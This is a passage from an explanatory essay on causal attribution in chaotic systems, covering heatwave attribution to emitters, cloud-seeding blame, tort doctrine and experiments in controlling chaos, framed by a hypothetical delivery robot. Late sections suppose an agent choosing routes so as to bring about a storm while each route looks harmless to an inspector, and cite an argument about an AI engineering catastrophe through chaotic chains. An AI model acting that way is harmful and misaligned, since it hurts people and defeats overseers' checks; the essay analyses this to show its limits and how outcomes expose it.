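Hannart and colleagues' worked example is the European heatwave of 2003, defined as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than average across the continent. The simulations suggested that such a summer would occur once every 350 to 2,500 years without human influence, and once every 100 to 1,000 years with it. From these ranges, they picked 1,250 and 125 years for illustration, so p₀ is 0.0008 and p₁ is 0.008. PN is then 0.9, while PS is only about 0.007. Emissions were very likely necessary for the heatwave, but far from sufficient to cause it in that year. If the values are instead 350 and 100 years, which are also within the ranges, PN falls to 0.71.

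The answer also depends on how we define the event. If the event is at least one such summer in 200 years, and the yearly odds stay constant, its probability rises from about 15% without emissions to 80% with them. PN and PS are then both about 0.8. Hannart and colleagues acknowledge that constant odds are unrealistic, because the climate was warming throughout. But the example shows how people who agree about the temperatures can still disagree about whether emissions caused "the heatwave" if they define the event differently. Some scientists have argued that no single event can be attributed to emissions because every event has many causes. Hannart and colleagues reply that this standard would require a cause to be both necessary and sufficient, and few causes are both.

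*Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory* (2019) warns that a low probability of necessary and sufficient causation (PNS) does not imply that there is no causal relationship. In its single-year example, PNS is only 0.0072, although emissions made the heatwave ten times as likely.

The formulas depend on two assumptions. The first is that the influence comes from outside the climate system, which is reasonable for emissions. The second is monotonicity, which here means that greenhouse gases never prevent a heatwave. Exceptions are bound to occur in a chaotic atmosphere, although Hannart and colleagues think they would be physically unrealistic for many kinds of event.

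The formulas then give only lower bounds, as the same paper notes. If the weather in the two worlds is independent, the probability that the 2003 heatwave would not have occurred that year without emissions is 1 − p₀, or 99.92%, rather than 90%. But an influence that changed only the sequence of weather, leaving the probability of a heatwave at 0.0008, would also give 99.92%. The fraction of attributable risk distinguishes the two cases, since it is 90% for emissions and zero for the other influence.

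Hannart and colleagues wanted the fraction to mean more than an increase in frequency, and they cite Pearl's complaint that "attributable risk" is a misnomer because it measures only that increase. For weather, it is safer to read the fraction as just an increase in frequency, and this is also the reading under which the robot is not to blame.

### Tracing heat to individual companies

Two 2025 papers in *Nature* extended attribution from emissions in general to named fossil fuel producers. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated how much income the world lost to extreme heat because of each of 111 producers. They included emissions from burning the fuel each producer sold.

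Researchers ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with different settings, first with all emissions and then with one producer's emissions removed. The difference between the two sets of runs gave the producer's contribution to global warming. They converted this into local changes in the temperature of the year's five hottest days, using patterns from 80 simulations by full climate models. Finally, they applied an estimated relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to those changes. In tropical regions, making those five days one degree hotter reduces growth by more than one percentage point.

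For 1991 to 2020, they attributed $28 trillion in losses to the 111 producers together, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron accounted for about 0.025°C of the warming by 2020 and $1.98 trillion of the losses, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion.

The simple model calculates a global average temperature and contains no storms or heatwaves, so removing a producer cannot change when or where they occur. Weather still matters in Callahan and Mankin's estimates for single events. They estimate that the five largest producers made the hottest days of 2003 in France 0.11°C hotter, and that Chevron's contribution cost the country $3 billion, with a range of $0.05 billion to $7.05 billion. For Russia in 2010, the estimated effect of Chevron's contribution ranges from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

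They present this as a test of "but for" causation, the legal requirement that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's actions. But if Chevron had never existed, France would almost certainly have had different weather in the summer of 2003, and probably no great heatwave. The calculation instead keeps the actual heatwave and makes it slightly cooler. That is a sensible way to leave out the reshuffling of the weather, but it isn't the comparison the legal phrase describes.

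Callahan and Mankin measure intensity because the fraction of attributable risk can be a poor guide to human losses. If a heatwave is two degrees hotter instead of one, it may do far more than twice the damage. Changes in probability can account for this if we calculate them for each level of damage, or compare the expected damage under the two alternatives.

The method has a narrow range of uses so far. Callahan and Mankin studied only heat and did not count the economic benefits of fossil energy. According to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*, people in North Carolina who suffered from Hurricane Helene could not readily apply the method to their losses. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that no climate lawsuit had yet led to liability damages when Callahan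 and Mankin's paper appeared.

Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, analysed 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023, taken from an international disaster database, and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. For each heatwave, they fitted a probability distribution to temperatures in the affected region, whose centre shifts as the globe warms. This let them compare the chance of such heat in the year it happened with its chance in the climate of 1850 to 1900.

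Warming had made all 213 heatwaves more likely. The median increase was about 20-fold for those in 2000 to 2009 and about 200-fold for those in 2010 to 2019. An estimated 55 of the heatwaves (95% interval 7 to 158) had become at least 10,000 times more likely, and Quilcaille and colleagues describe these as virtually impossible without climate change. The 180 producers together accounted for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity.

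Emissions from even the smallest single producer, the Russian coal company Elgaugol, made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. Saudi Aramco's emissions did the same for 51 heatwaves, although they made the 213 heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average, according to Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense heatwaves*.

Such large ratios come partly from dividing by a tiny preindustrial probability. Quilcaille and colleagues estimated each producer's contribution in two ways, by removing its emissions from today's climate and by adding them alone to a climate without the other producers' emissions. They then averaged the two results and divided by the preindustrial probability.

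Suppose that a heatwave had a yearly chance of one in ten million before industrialization and has a chance of one in a hundred now, and that each equal step of warming multiplied the chance by the same factor. A company responsible for 1% of the warming would have raised the original chance by only 12% if it had been the only emitter. Removing its contribution to today's warming would lower the present chance by about 0.11 percentage points. The average of these two effects is about 0.054 points, which is more than 5,000 times the original chance, and nearly all of it comes from the second comparison, in which everyone else has already warmed the planet.

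So the ratio does not support Quilcaille and colleagues' statement that such a company's emissions alone would have made these heatwaves possible. The change in probability is more informative. In the example, given what everyone else has emitted, the company adds between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points to the yearly chance of a heatwave.

Scientific American reported that the climate scientist Karsten Haustein praised the study for bringing attribution to "the next level", but that uncertainties remain high for many events because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare. For the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States, the central estimate is an increase of more than 10,000-fold, and the lower limit is sevenfold. The disaster database lists only nine heatwaves for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean together. Gizmodo reported that Quilcaille told Nature he could not, as a scientist,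 assign legal responsibility for the events.

The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports the highest confidence in attributing heat, cold and other events that a warmer atmosphere strongly affects. It reports the lowest confidence for thunderstorms and tornadoes, which depend on small-scale motions that global models represent badly.

### How many runs a small shift requires

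Ensembles for event attribution typically contain 10 to 100 runs, according to Hannart and colleagues. An event with a yearly chance of one in 1,250 would usually not occur in a hundred simulated years. Climate scientists therefore fit a smooth curve to all the simulated temperatures and use its tail to estimate the probability of rare extremes. This works only if the curve has the right shape where there is little or no data.

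Simply counting events takes far more runs. Suppose that an action raises the risk of a death from 1.0% to 1.1%. An engineer accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one. The number of runs needed for each alternative is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 163,000 runs with the action and as many without it. A common shortcut, which treats both risks as 1.0% in the square brackets, gives 155,000. For a shift a tenth as large, from 1.0% to 1.01%, almost 16 million runs of each kind are needed. With only a hundred of each, the expected numbers of deaths are 1.1 and 1.0, so finding no difference would not show that the action has no effect.

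Near-term hazards can require far fewer runs. To compare two routes, a simulator can use the same pedestrians and traffic in both runs of a pair. If the riskier route adds deaths without preventing any, the two runs differ in deaths only when that route caused one, and about 8,000 pairs are enough. After a few weeks of simulated weather, the two histories have become independent, and the number needed goes back up to 163,000.

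### Mistaking noise for an effect

A researcher who compares only one run with another can make the opposite mistake and see an effect that isn't there. Researchers often change one condition in a regional weather simulation, run it again and treat the difference as the effect of the change. In *Seeding Chaos*, Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018) found that in one such program, the Weather Research and Forecasting Model, any change produces tiny errors throughout the simulated region, faster than any physical signal could travel.

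The errors seem to come from the way the program calculates how temperature, wind and other quantities vary from place to place. Each calculation uses several neighbouring grid points, so a difference as small as a rounding error can spread across all of them at every time step. Ancell's *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments* describes an experiment in which a change in soil moisture sent noise across the map at 3,800 kilometres an hour, about three times the speed of sound. Forty minutes later, the temperature 2,000 kilometres away differed by about a hundred-thousandth of a degree.

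Such noise is probably harmless in dry, calm air, but it grows rapidly where moist air is rising to form storms. Rainfall far from the altered soil began to differ after two or three hours, and within a day the noise can produce changes as large as a region of heavy rain or a rotating thunderstorm. Someone studying irrigation could easily conclude, wrongly, that watering fields in one state causes storms in another.

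Filtering the model's output did not remove the problem. *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments* (Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues, 2018) proposes two statistical techniques that look for patterns across many simulations and may separate the physical response from the noise. As a simple precaution, researchers can also add a placebo, a change that could not plausibly affect how often storms occur, such as altering one temperature by a millionth of a degree. If irrigation changes the frequency of storms no more than the placebo does, the experiment has found no effect of irrigation on that frequency. One pair of runs is not enough for this comparison, because both changes will rearrange the storms.

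The same applies to a delivery robot's world model. If the robot simulates taking Mill Street once and Canal Street once, and a cyclone appears only after Mill Street, the result gives it no reason to prefer either street, even if the simulated weather is perfectly realistic.

### Hurricanes and floods blamed on cloud seeding

Cloud seeding means dropping particles into a cloud so that more of its water freezes or falls as rain. It is a hard case because the people who do it intend to change the weather, and some have been blamed for disasters that soon followed.

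On 13 October 1947, aircraft from a research programme called Project Cirrus dropped about 80 kilograms of crushed dry ice into a hurricane off Florida. The storm was heading out to sea, but when the scientists returned the next day, it had turned sharply and was moving west. On 15 October it struck Savannah, Georgia, killing one person and causing $2 million in damage. Irving Langmuir, who directed the General Electric laboratory behind the experiment, announced that he was "99% sure" the seeding had changed the storm's course, as NOAA's *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment* recounts, and people threatened to sue.

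The head of the Weather Bureau, Francis Reichelderfer, had three of his staff look for an earlier hurricane that had followed a similar track without seeding. They found one, and the threats of lawsuits eventually faded. But a precedent shows only that p₀ is above zero. If one in fifty unseeded hurricanes turned like that, and half of all seeded ones did, the precedent would exist but the fraction of attributable risk would be 96%. Langmuir had even less support for his certainty, since he had seen only one seeded hurricane and could not estimate p₁ from it.

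Later experiments ran into the same difficulty. In Project STORMFURY, which lasted from 1962 to 1983, researchers seeded four hurricanes on eight days. Winds fell by 10% to 30% on four of those days, and the researchers attributed the lack of weakening on the other four to poor seeding or badly chosen clouds. In the 1980s, researchers found that unseeded hurricanes often weaken in the same way, when a new ring of clouds forms around the eye. Hurricanes also turned out to contain too little of the supercooled water that seeding requires. This shortage is better evidence about 1947 than the similar track was, because it suggests that seeding barely changes the odds of anything a hurricane does.

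Floods in central Texas on 4 July 2025 killed more than 100 people. Many people online blamed Rainmaker, a start-up that had seeded clouds in the state shortly before. Czopek (2025), in *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding, not a corporation’s cloud seeding*, reported that Rainmaker's last seeding was on 2 July, of two clouds that had disappeared by 4 p.m. that day, more than 24 hours before the storm. The cloud-seeding researcher Bart Geerts, after speaking to Rainmaker's president, said the seeding took place on 1 July, at least 30 miles from the area that drains into the flooded river.

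The meteorologists interviewed for Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding or dam release* agreed that seeding had not caused the disaster. The particles last for hours at most, and seeding cannot create a storm. The climate scientist Daniel Swain said it usually adds about 5% more rain, and 15% at most. The storm drew on moisture left over from a tropical storm. It involved huge amounts of water and energy, according to the atmospheric physicist Edward Gryspeerdt, quoted by DW, and seeding can supply neither. KSAT's *Cloud seeding did not cause Hill Country flooding* (2025) gives a rough estimate that, even if someone had seeded the storm itself, seeding might have accounted for about 1.5 of the 13 inches of rain. Geerts expected very little difference even then.

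All of this concerns the direct physical effect of the particles and does not exclude a chaotic connection. If errors in the positions of single clouds double in hours or less, as Lorenz thought, the flight might have changed where thunderstorms formed a day or two later. The flood came from thunderstorms that stayed over one area, and a slightly different arrangement might have sent the water into another valley. Swain's statement that there was essentially no chance seeding influenced the flood is therefore right about probabilities, but too strong if it means exactly the same flood would have happened without the flight.

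That is no reason to blame Rainmaker, because any aircraft or irrigation system in Texas that week might equally have sent the storm to that valley or kept a worse one away. Greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, make extreme rain more likely wherever storms form, because they increase the moisture in the air. Swain estimated that past warming had made this storm's rain 10% to 15% more intense, although no formal attribution study was yet available.

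### Shifts too small to detect

An action can change the probability of harm even if no experiment could detect the change. Suppose each robot trip adds a one in ten million chance of killing someone. No feasible test of a single trip would reveal any danger, but a fleet that makes 100 million trips a year would kill about ten people a year. A rule that ignored undetectable changes in probability would allow these deaths.

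Philosophers have debated this problem for greenhouse gas emissions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that taking a Sunday drive for fun harms no one, because climate change results from a vast total of emissions and one drive adds nothing noticeable to it. John Broome replies that the drive does expected harm. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, nobody can know which people one drive will hurt or help, but each extra tonne emitted makes the overall prospects slightly worse.

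Callahan and Mankin found that losses from heat rise almost in proportion to emissions, by $834 billion for each extra 1% of the total emitted between 1850 and 2020. People emitted roughly 2,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in that time, so the loss is about $35 a tonne if we ignore methane. At that rate, a drive that burns four litres of petrol would do about 30 cents' worth of damage.

Mark Budolfson has objected to this way of reasoning in general. The expected effect of one act can be far smaller than the average effect if something absorbs small changes. When one customer stops buying chicken, for example, a supermarket may simply throw away one more bird and order as many as before. The proportional losses in Callahan and Mankin's study can't fully answer this objection, because the study's smooth equations assume there are no thresholds. But no known process in the atmosphere cancels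 out small changes as the supermarket does. Even an amount of carbon dioxide too small to notice traps heat, so Broome's view seems better for emissions.

The absence of a detectable shift is therefore reassuring only if we can explain it. Mixing explains it for the robot's push on the air, but not for the carbon dioxide from the robot's electricity, which we can include in a calculation even though no ensemble would show its effect. When we have neither an explanation nor a calculation, we can only use the sample size to estimate how large a shift could have gone unnoticed.

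### Which people and outcomes to count together

A shift calculated for a whole population can hide a risk that moves from one group to another. If a company sends its robots through a poor district instead of a rich one, causing two more accidents a year in the first and two fewer in the second, the shift for the city is zero. Callahan and Mankin's losses are similarly uneven. They fall most heavily on the tropics, while cooler regions lose little and by some calculations gain. To prevent such cancellation, we can calculate the shift for each group and add up only the increases:

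harm = Σ (people in the group) × max{0, p₁ − p₀}.

This also lets us count the patients Treatment 2 kills without counting the storms. The drug lowers the risk overall, but if it kills exactly the 20 in every 100 patients who have an allergy, we can count them separately. Half of them would have recovered untreated, so the drug causes 10 extra deaths among them, which matches the expected harm in Richens and colleagues' formula.

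If no test can identify the patients at risk, the treatment lowers everybody's risk, so the formula counts no harm. Many doctors would still object to a drug that kills a fifth of those who take it. We can account for this by separating kinds of death, as Unruh suggests for the ambulance. The chance of dying from the drug rises from zero to 20%, so the formula now counts 20 extra deaths per 100 patients. That is twice the previous figure, because half of the patients killed by the drug would otherwise have died of the disease.

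| What the calculation separates | Extra deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Patients with and without the allergy | 10 |
| Deaths from the drug and from the disease | 20 |

The data are the same in each row, so we can't choose between the figures using probabilities alone. We have to separate people only by differences that someone could have found out before acting, such as the allergy. If we instead described every molecule of each person and the state of the air, each person's chance of dying would be zero or one in a deterministic world, and all the storm deaths would again count as effects of the action.

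### What the baseline leaves out

The change in probability also depends on the baseline. A robot's delivery probably makes the street safer if it replaces a trip by car, but it adds a small risk compared with no delivery. Both comparisons may be correct, and someone has to decide which one matters.

The date from which a producer's emissions are counted can change the losses attributed to it by more than a trillion dollars. For a producer responsible for 5% of global emissions, Callahan and Mankin attribute $4.2 trillion in heat losses if they count emissions from 1850. The figure falls to $3.3 trillion if they count from 1977, when ExxonMobil's scientists made their first successful projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion from 1990, around the time a scientific consensus formed. They regard the choice of starting date as a matter for courts rather than for science.

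Their baseline also removes a company's emissions while keeping everything else the same, including other companies' oil sales. If Chevron had never drilled a well, other companies would probably have sold some of the same oil, so Chevron's true effect on the climate is probably smaller than this baseline implies. Arms traders use the same reasoning as an excuse when they say that someone else would have sold the weapons. If the baseline let competitors replace the missing oil, every company in a crowded market could claim to have changed almost nothing, although together they changed a great deal.

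Removing each producer in turn can give contributions that add up to more than the total increase. Suppose that the chance of a flood is 1% with neither of two companies, 2% with either one alone and 6% with both. Removing either company lowers the chance by 4 percentage points, so the two contributions add up to 8 points, although the total increase is only 5. Adding each company alone gives 1 point each, or 2 in total. Averaging the two methods gives 2.5 points each, which adds up correctly. This is why Quilcaille and colleagues used an average, even though it poorly describes the effect any company would have had alone.

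### The person who was actually hurt

Some people hold that what happened to the actual victim matters, whatever the odds were. Hannart and colleagues describe someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted public place and hits a person a kilometre away. The slightest gust of wind could have saved the victim, so the probability that firing was a sufficient cause (PS) is close to zero. The victim would have been unhurt if nobody had fired, so the probability that firing was a necessary cause (PN) is close to one. Hannart and colleagues think only PN matters to a court.

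Like the gunman's shot, the robot's choice to take Mill Street was very unlikely to harm the victim, and the woman who drowned would very probably have lived without it. A court that considered only whether the victim would otherwise have been safe could not distinguish the two cases. They differ in how much each action changed the probability of harm. Firing the gun raised the chance of a bullet wound from zero to something small, so the fraction of attributable risk is 100%. The robot's fraction is zero because taking Mill Street did not raise the woman's chance of drowning.

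The proposal is harder to apply when two gunmen fire equally carelessly in different places and only one hits someone. Both shots raised the probability of injury by the same amount, yet most people think the gunman who hit someone owes his victim something that the other gunman doesn't owe anyone. Hannart and colleagues distinguish between a planner, who has to choose before anyone is hurt and can use only probabilities, and a plaintiff, who comes afterwards with an injury. Following this distinction, one can use the change in probability to decide whether an action is a candidate for blame, and the actual injury to decide whom to compensate. The robot would then owe the drowned woman nothing, but the gunman who hit someone would have to compensate his victim.

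But knowing the change in probability is often not enough to identify the victims. Suppose again that an action raises the risk of death from 1.0% to 1.2% among 100,000 people. It adds 200 deaths to the 1,000 expected anyway, and nothing distinguishes the families of the 200 from the rest. Callahan and Mankin mention one solution, proportional liability, under which each of the 1,200 families would receive a sixth of its loss. Many civil courts instead ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If they use the fraction of attributable risk as that probability, no family receives anything, because one sixth is less than one half.

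## Limiting responsibility to what could be foreseen

Someone who sues over an injury usually has to show both that it would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct (the "but for" test) and that the conduct was closely enough connected to the injury to count as its *proximate cause*. The robot's choice of Mill Street very probably passes the "but for" test for the woman's drowning, so a claim by her family would depend on proximate cause.

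Many courts limit responsibility to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The best-known American case is Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the guards may have been careless towards the man, but that nothing about a small parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to someone standing so far away. He held that the railway had breached no duty to her, so he did not need to consider proximate cause. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the whole world, and that judges cut off the chain of consequences at some point for reasons of "practical politics".

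Two cases about a ship called the Wagon Mound ended differently because the courts reached different conclusions about what the ship's operators should have foreseen. In 1951 the ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and it caught fire. The trial judge found that nobody could reasonably have known such oil would burn on water, and in 1961 the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators did not have to pay for the damage to the wharf. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire brought their own case with different evidence, and the judge in that case found that a fire was foreseeable, but only as a remote possibility. In 1966 the Privy Council held the operators liable, because an alert engineer would have known of the risk and could have stopped the leak at no cost.

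### The risk that made the conduct wrong

Courts commonly require that the injury come from the risk that made the conduct wrongful, not just that the defendant could have foreseen some harm. Suppose an adult gives a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on somebody's foot and breaks a toe. The adult would be liable for a shooting but not for the broken toe, because giving a child a loaded gun is wrong due to the risk that the child will shoot someone, not the weight of the gun.

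In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), Justice Fell of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered an accident that resembles the robot's case. Berry was driving a tram through the borough in a violent windstorm, going considerably faster than the borough's limit of eight miles an hour for trams. A large chestnut tree blew down onto the tram, crushing the roof and injuring him. He sued the borough for leaving the tree standing, and the jury found the borough negligent. The borough argued that Berry's speed had caused the accident by bringing the tram under the tree at the moment the tree fell.

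Fell found this argument ingenious but "somewhat sophistical". He thought it was "the merest chance" that Berry's speed had put him there. A slow tram might just as easily have been under the tree, and a fast one might have been safely past it. Fell added that speed might have mattered if the tree had already been lying across the track, because a fast tram might have been unable to avoid it. The borough also argued that the speed had made the injury worse. Fell accepted that it might have, but saw no way for a jury to work out by how much.

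Simple arithmetic supports his main point. A tram ten metres long takes about 2.8 seconds to pass a given spot at eight miles an hour, and about 1.4 seconds at sixteen. If the tree is equally likely to fall at any moment, doubling the speed halves the chance that it lands on the tram. The accident would very probably not have happened at the legal speed, but speeding made accidents of that kind less likely, while making the tram more likely to run into a tree that had already fallen. A court therefore has to consider the kind of accident that actually happened. By the same reasoning, if the robot broke the speed limit on Mill Street, its owner would be responsible for a pedestrian it hit but not for the cyclone.

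Judges also reason in the opposite direction, from a raised risk to a cause. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a woman had taken twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug and developed a rare, fatal lung disease. Nobody could prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. A federal appeals court held that if conduct is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of injury more likely, and that kind of injury follows, a court may find that the conduct caused it. This rule helps some victims who could not otherwise prove their case, but it would not help the drowned woman's family, because the robot's choice of street made no injury more likely.

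Legislators can remove these limits. An American law of 1908 makes a railway liable to an injured employee if its negligence played any part in causing the injury, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2011 that the usual standards of proximate cause do not apply. Taken literally, the law would require a railway that once let a train run too fast to compensate every employee injured by a storm in later years. Justice Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, relied on juries' common sense to prevent such awards.

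### What the agent can tell before it acts

Fell wrote that "no foresight could have predicted" where Berry would be when the tree fell. That was true for any tram driver in 1899, but an agent with better forecasts might predict such a coincidence, and the same action would then be judged differently.

Suppose the robot passes ten junctions and can turn left or right at each, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good routes. After each route there is a 1% chance of a storm on a certain coast. If the robot chooses blindly, the chance of the storm is 1% whichever route it takes. Now suppose that it can tell which routes lead to the storm and wants the storm to happen. It will succeed unless none of the 1,024 routes leads there. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does is

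1 − 0.99¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 99.997%.

Similarly, to someone who knows nothing about a safe's combination lock, each four-digit code has one chance in 10,000 of opening it. But a burglar who has learned the code knows it will open the safe, so he could not defend himself by saying that his code was no more likely to work than the other 9,999.

The probability must therefore take into account what the agent knew when it acted. It should also apply to the agent's whole *policy*, the rule by which it chooses an action on the basis of what it observes. If s is what the agent observes and π(s) is the action its policy then selects, the probability of the storm under the policy is

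P(storm | π) = Σ P(s) × P(storm | s, π(s)),

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe. A blind policy gives 1%, and the policy of looking for a storm gives 99.997%. An inspector who examined the robot's routes one at a time, without knowing what the robot knew, would find that every one of them carries a 1% chance. But over a hundred such trips the inspector would expect one storm from a blind robot and about a hundred from one that steers, so counting outcomes can expose the policy even if nobody can read the robot's forecasts.

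An agent with imperfect forecasts has partial control. Suppose the robot's forecasts flag every route that leads to the storm but also flag some harmless ones, and it picks a flagged route at random:

| Share of harmless routes wrongly flagged | Chance of the storm |
|---|---|
| All (the forecasts are useless) | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| None | 99.997% |

How often a perfect forecaster could bring about the storm depends on whether the routes' outcomes are independent. Suppose that in nine years out of ten the sea is too cool for the storm to form, and that in the tenth year each route has a 10% chance of leading to it. Each route's average chance is still 1%, but even a perfect forecaster could now bring about the storm in only one year out of ten. Small actions let an agent choose only among the futures that slow conditions, such as sea temperature, allow.

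### Steering a chaotic system

Nobody can forecast storms route by route, but small pushes can steer a chaotic system if the controller's forecasts are good enough. Such a system typically has many repeating motions that it could follow but never keeps to, because the slightest error carries it away, much as a pencil balanced on its point falls over. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small, well-timed changes to one adjustable setting can hold the system in a repeating motion chosen in advance. The method works from past measurements, so it does not need the system's equations. But the controller may have to wait a long time before the system comes near the chosen motion, and noise can knock it away again. Within months, physicists had used the method to switch a real chaotic system between two repeating motions at will.

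In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) made the task more realistic by hiding the system's exact state from the controller. They used Lorenz's three-variable model, whose path on a graph looks like a butterfly's two wings, and tried to keep it on one wing. One run of the model stood in for nature. The controller received noisy measurements of this run and made three forecasts from slightly different estimates of its state. Whenever any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller gave the run a series of small pushes, based on the difference between a forecast that crossed and one that did not.

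With pushes about 3.5% as large as a typical measurement error, nature stayed on its wing for all 8,000 time steps in 39 of 40 trials. Randomly chosen pushes did not work, and neither did pushes based on forecasts that looked less than about two and a half loops ahead, which is roughly how long the model takes to change wings. Each push was still about 9% of the distance the system moved in one time step. A robot's push on the atmosphere is a far smaller fraction of the wind.

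Later experiments extended the idea to larger systems. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small perturbations to prevent extreme events in another simple model, although their controller had only partial and imperfect observations. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) changes the force that drives an eight-variable chaotic model, then uses a type of neural network to bring the model back close to its original range of behaviour. For weather, this would be closer to preserving a climate than to controlling a particular storm.

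The most realistic test so far involves a simulated tropical cyclone. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) let a controller remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air around the storm once an hour for three days. The controller used a hundred simulations of the next hour to choose where to remove it. The storm weakened in five of six experiments, all except the one with the tightest limits on the interventions. The best place to intervene was about 250 kilometres from the centre.

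Sawada and colleagues suggest that each intervention might cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, far less than in earlier proposals for weakening cyclones. But removing half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres over that area would mean removing nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. They say they did not aim to show that real cyclones can be controlled.

Miyoshi and Sun's experiment and Sawada and colleagues' experiment both assume a perfect model, because "nature" is a run of the same model that the controller uses for its forecasts. The controller doesn't know nature's exact state, but it is never wrong about how the system behaves. Sawada and colleagues criticize older studies for the stronger assumption that the controller can see indefinitely far ahead. Those studies compared a storm with and without an intervention over periods longer than anyone could forecast.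 A controller of the real atmosphere would have neither a perfect model nor unlimited foresight.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that no intelligence could carry out a plan that depends on a long chain of chaotic events. Its example is an AI that tries to cause an eventual catastrophe by saying something that makes a person use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. A pinball player faces the same limit, because nobody can plan a shot in which the ball bounces more than a few times. A better player can still react faster or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Similarly, controlling the weather would require adjusting the inputs every day as new uncertainties grow.

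The experiments are consistent with this view, because their controllers succeed by correcting the system repeatedly, and they can predict each correction's effect over a short time. An agent that steered storms this way would have to keep intervening until shortly before the storm, and an ordinary ensemble could show how its later interventions changed the storm's probability. The agent could not get such control from a single turn into Mill Street months earlier.

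### How far ahead forecasts can reach

AI weather models have raised the question of whether people will soon be able to foresee further ahead. They are fast and often more accurate than physics-based models. But Selz and Craig (2023) pointed out in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that anyone relying on Pangu, the AI model in which tiny differences failed to grow, would wrongly conclude that precise enough measurements could make weather predictable without limit.

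Selz and Craig later tested five more AI models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). In each experiment, they started five runs from states that differed by a thousandth of the present uncertainty about the weather. In a physics-based model, the differences grew quickly where it was raining and then spread. Shrinking the starting error helped less and less, and forecasts reached a limit of about 12 to 13 days by their measure. None of the AI models consistently behaved this way. Pangu and Aurora showed no rapid early growth. Some others did, but only because of numerical noise, which had little to do with where it was raining. For two of them, the rapid growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

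All these runs began on a single date in June 2021, as did those in the next study. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four AI models designed to produce whole ensembles. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of errors at small scales. The evidence is clearest for NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning. At scales of about 400 kilometres, the other three began with nearly as much variation as they could have, so there was little growth left to test. NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth as much, and its variation shrank in the first hours instead of growing.

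In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining, which leaves small and fast motions out of the training data. They trained twelve neural networks of the same design on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. The network trained on the full data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. The published versions of Pangu show the same trade-off. The version that advances a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances an hour at a time comes closer to the butterfly effect but gives useful forecasts for only 2 days.

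So a model may be accurate partly because it ignores the differences between one street and another. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run the weather backwards, which worked for 6.5 days with real weather data. But these models lack the butterfly effect too, so nobody could use them to trace a cyclone back to a robot. Getting much better at predicting storms therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent any better at using trivial actions to choose which storms occur.

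The most striking challenge to the limit is *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025). Vonich and Hakim took 732 forecasts made with GraphCast, another AI model, and adjusted the starting state of each until the forecast matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days.

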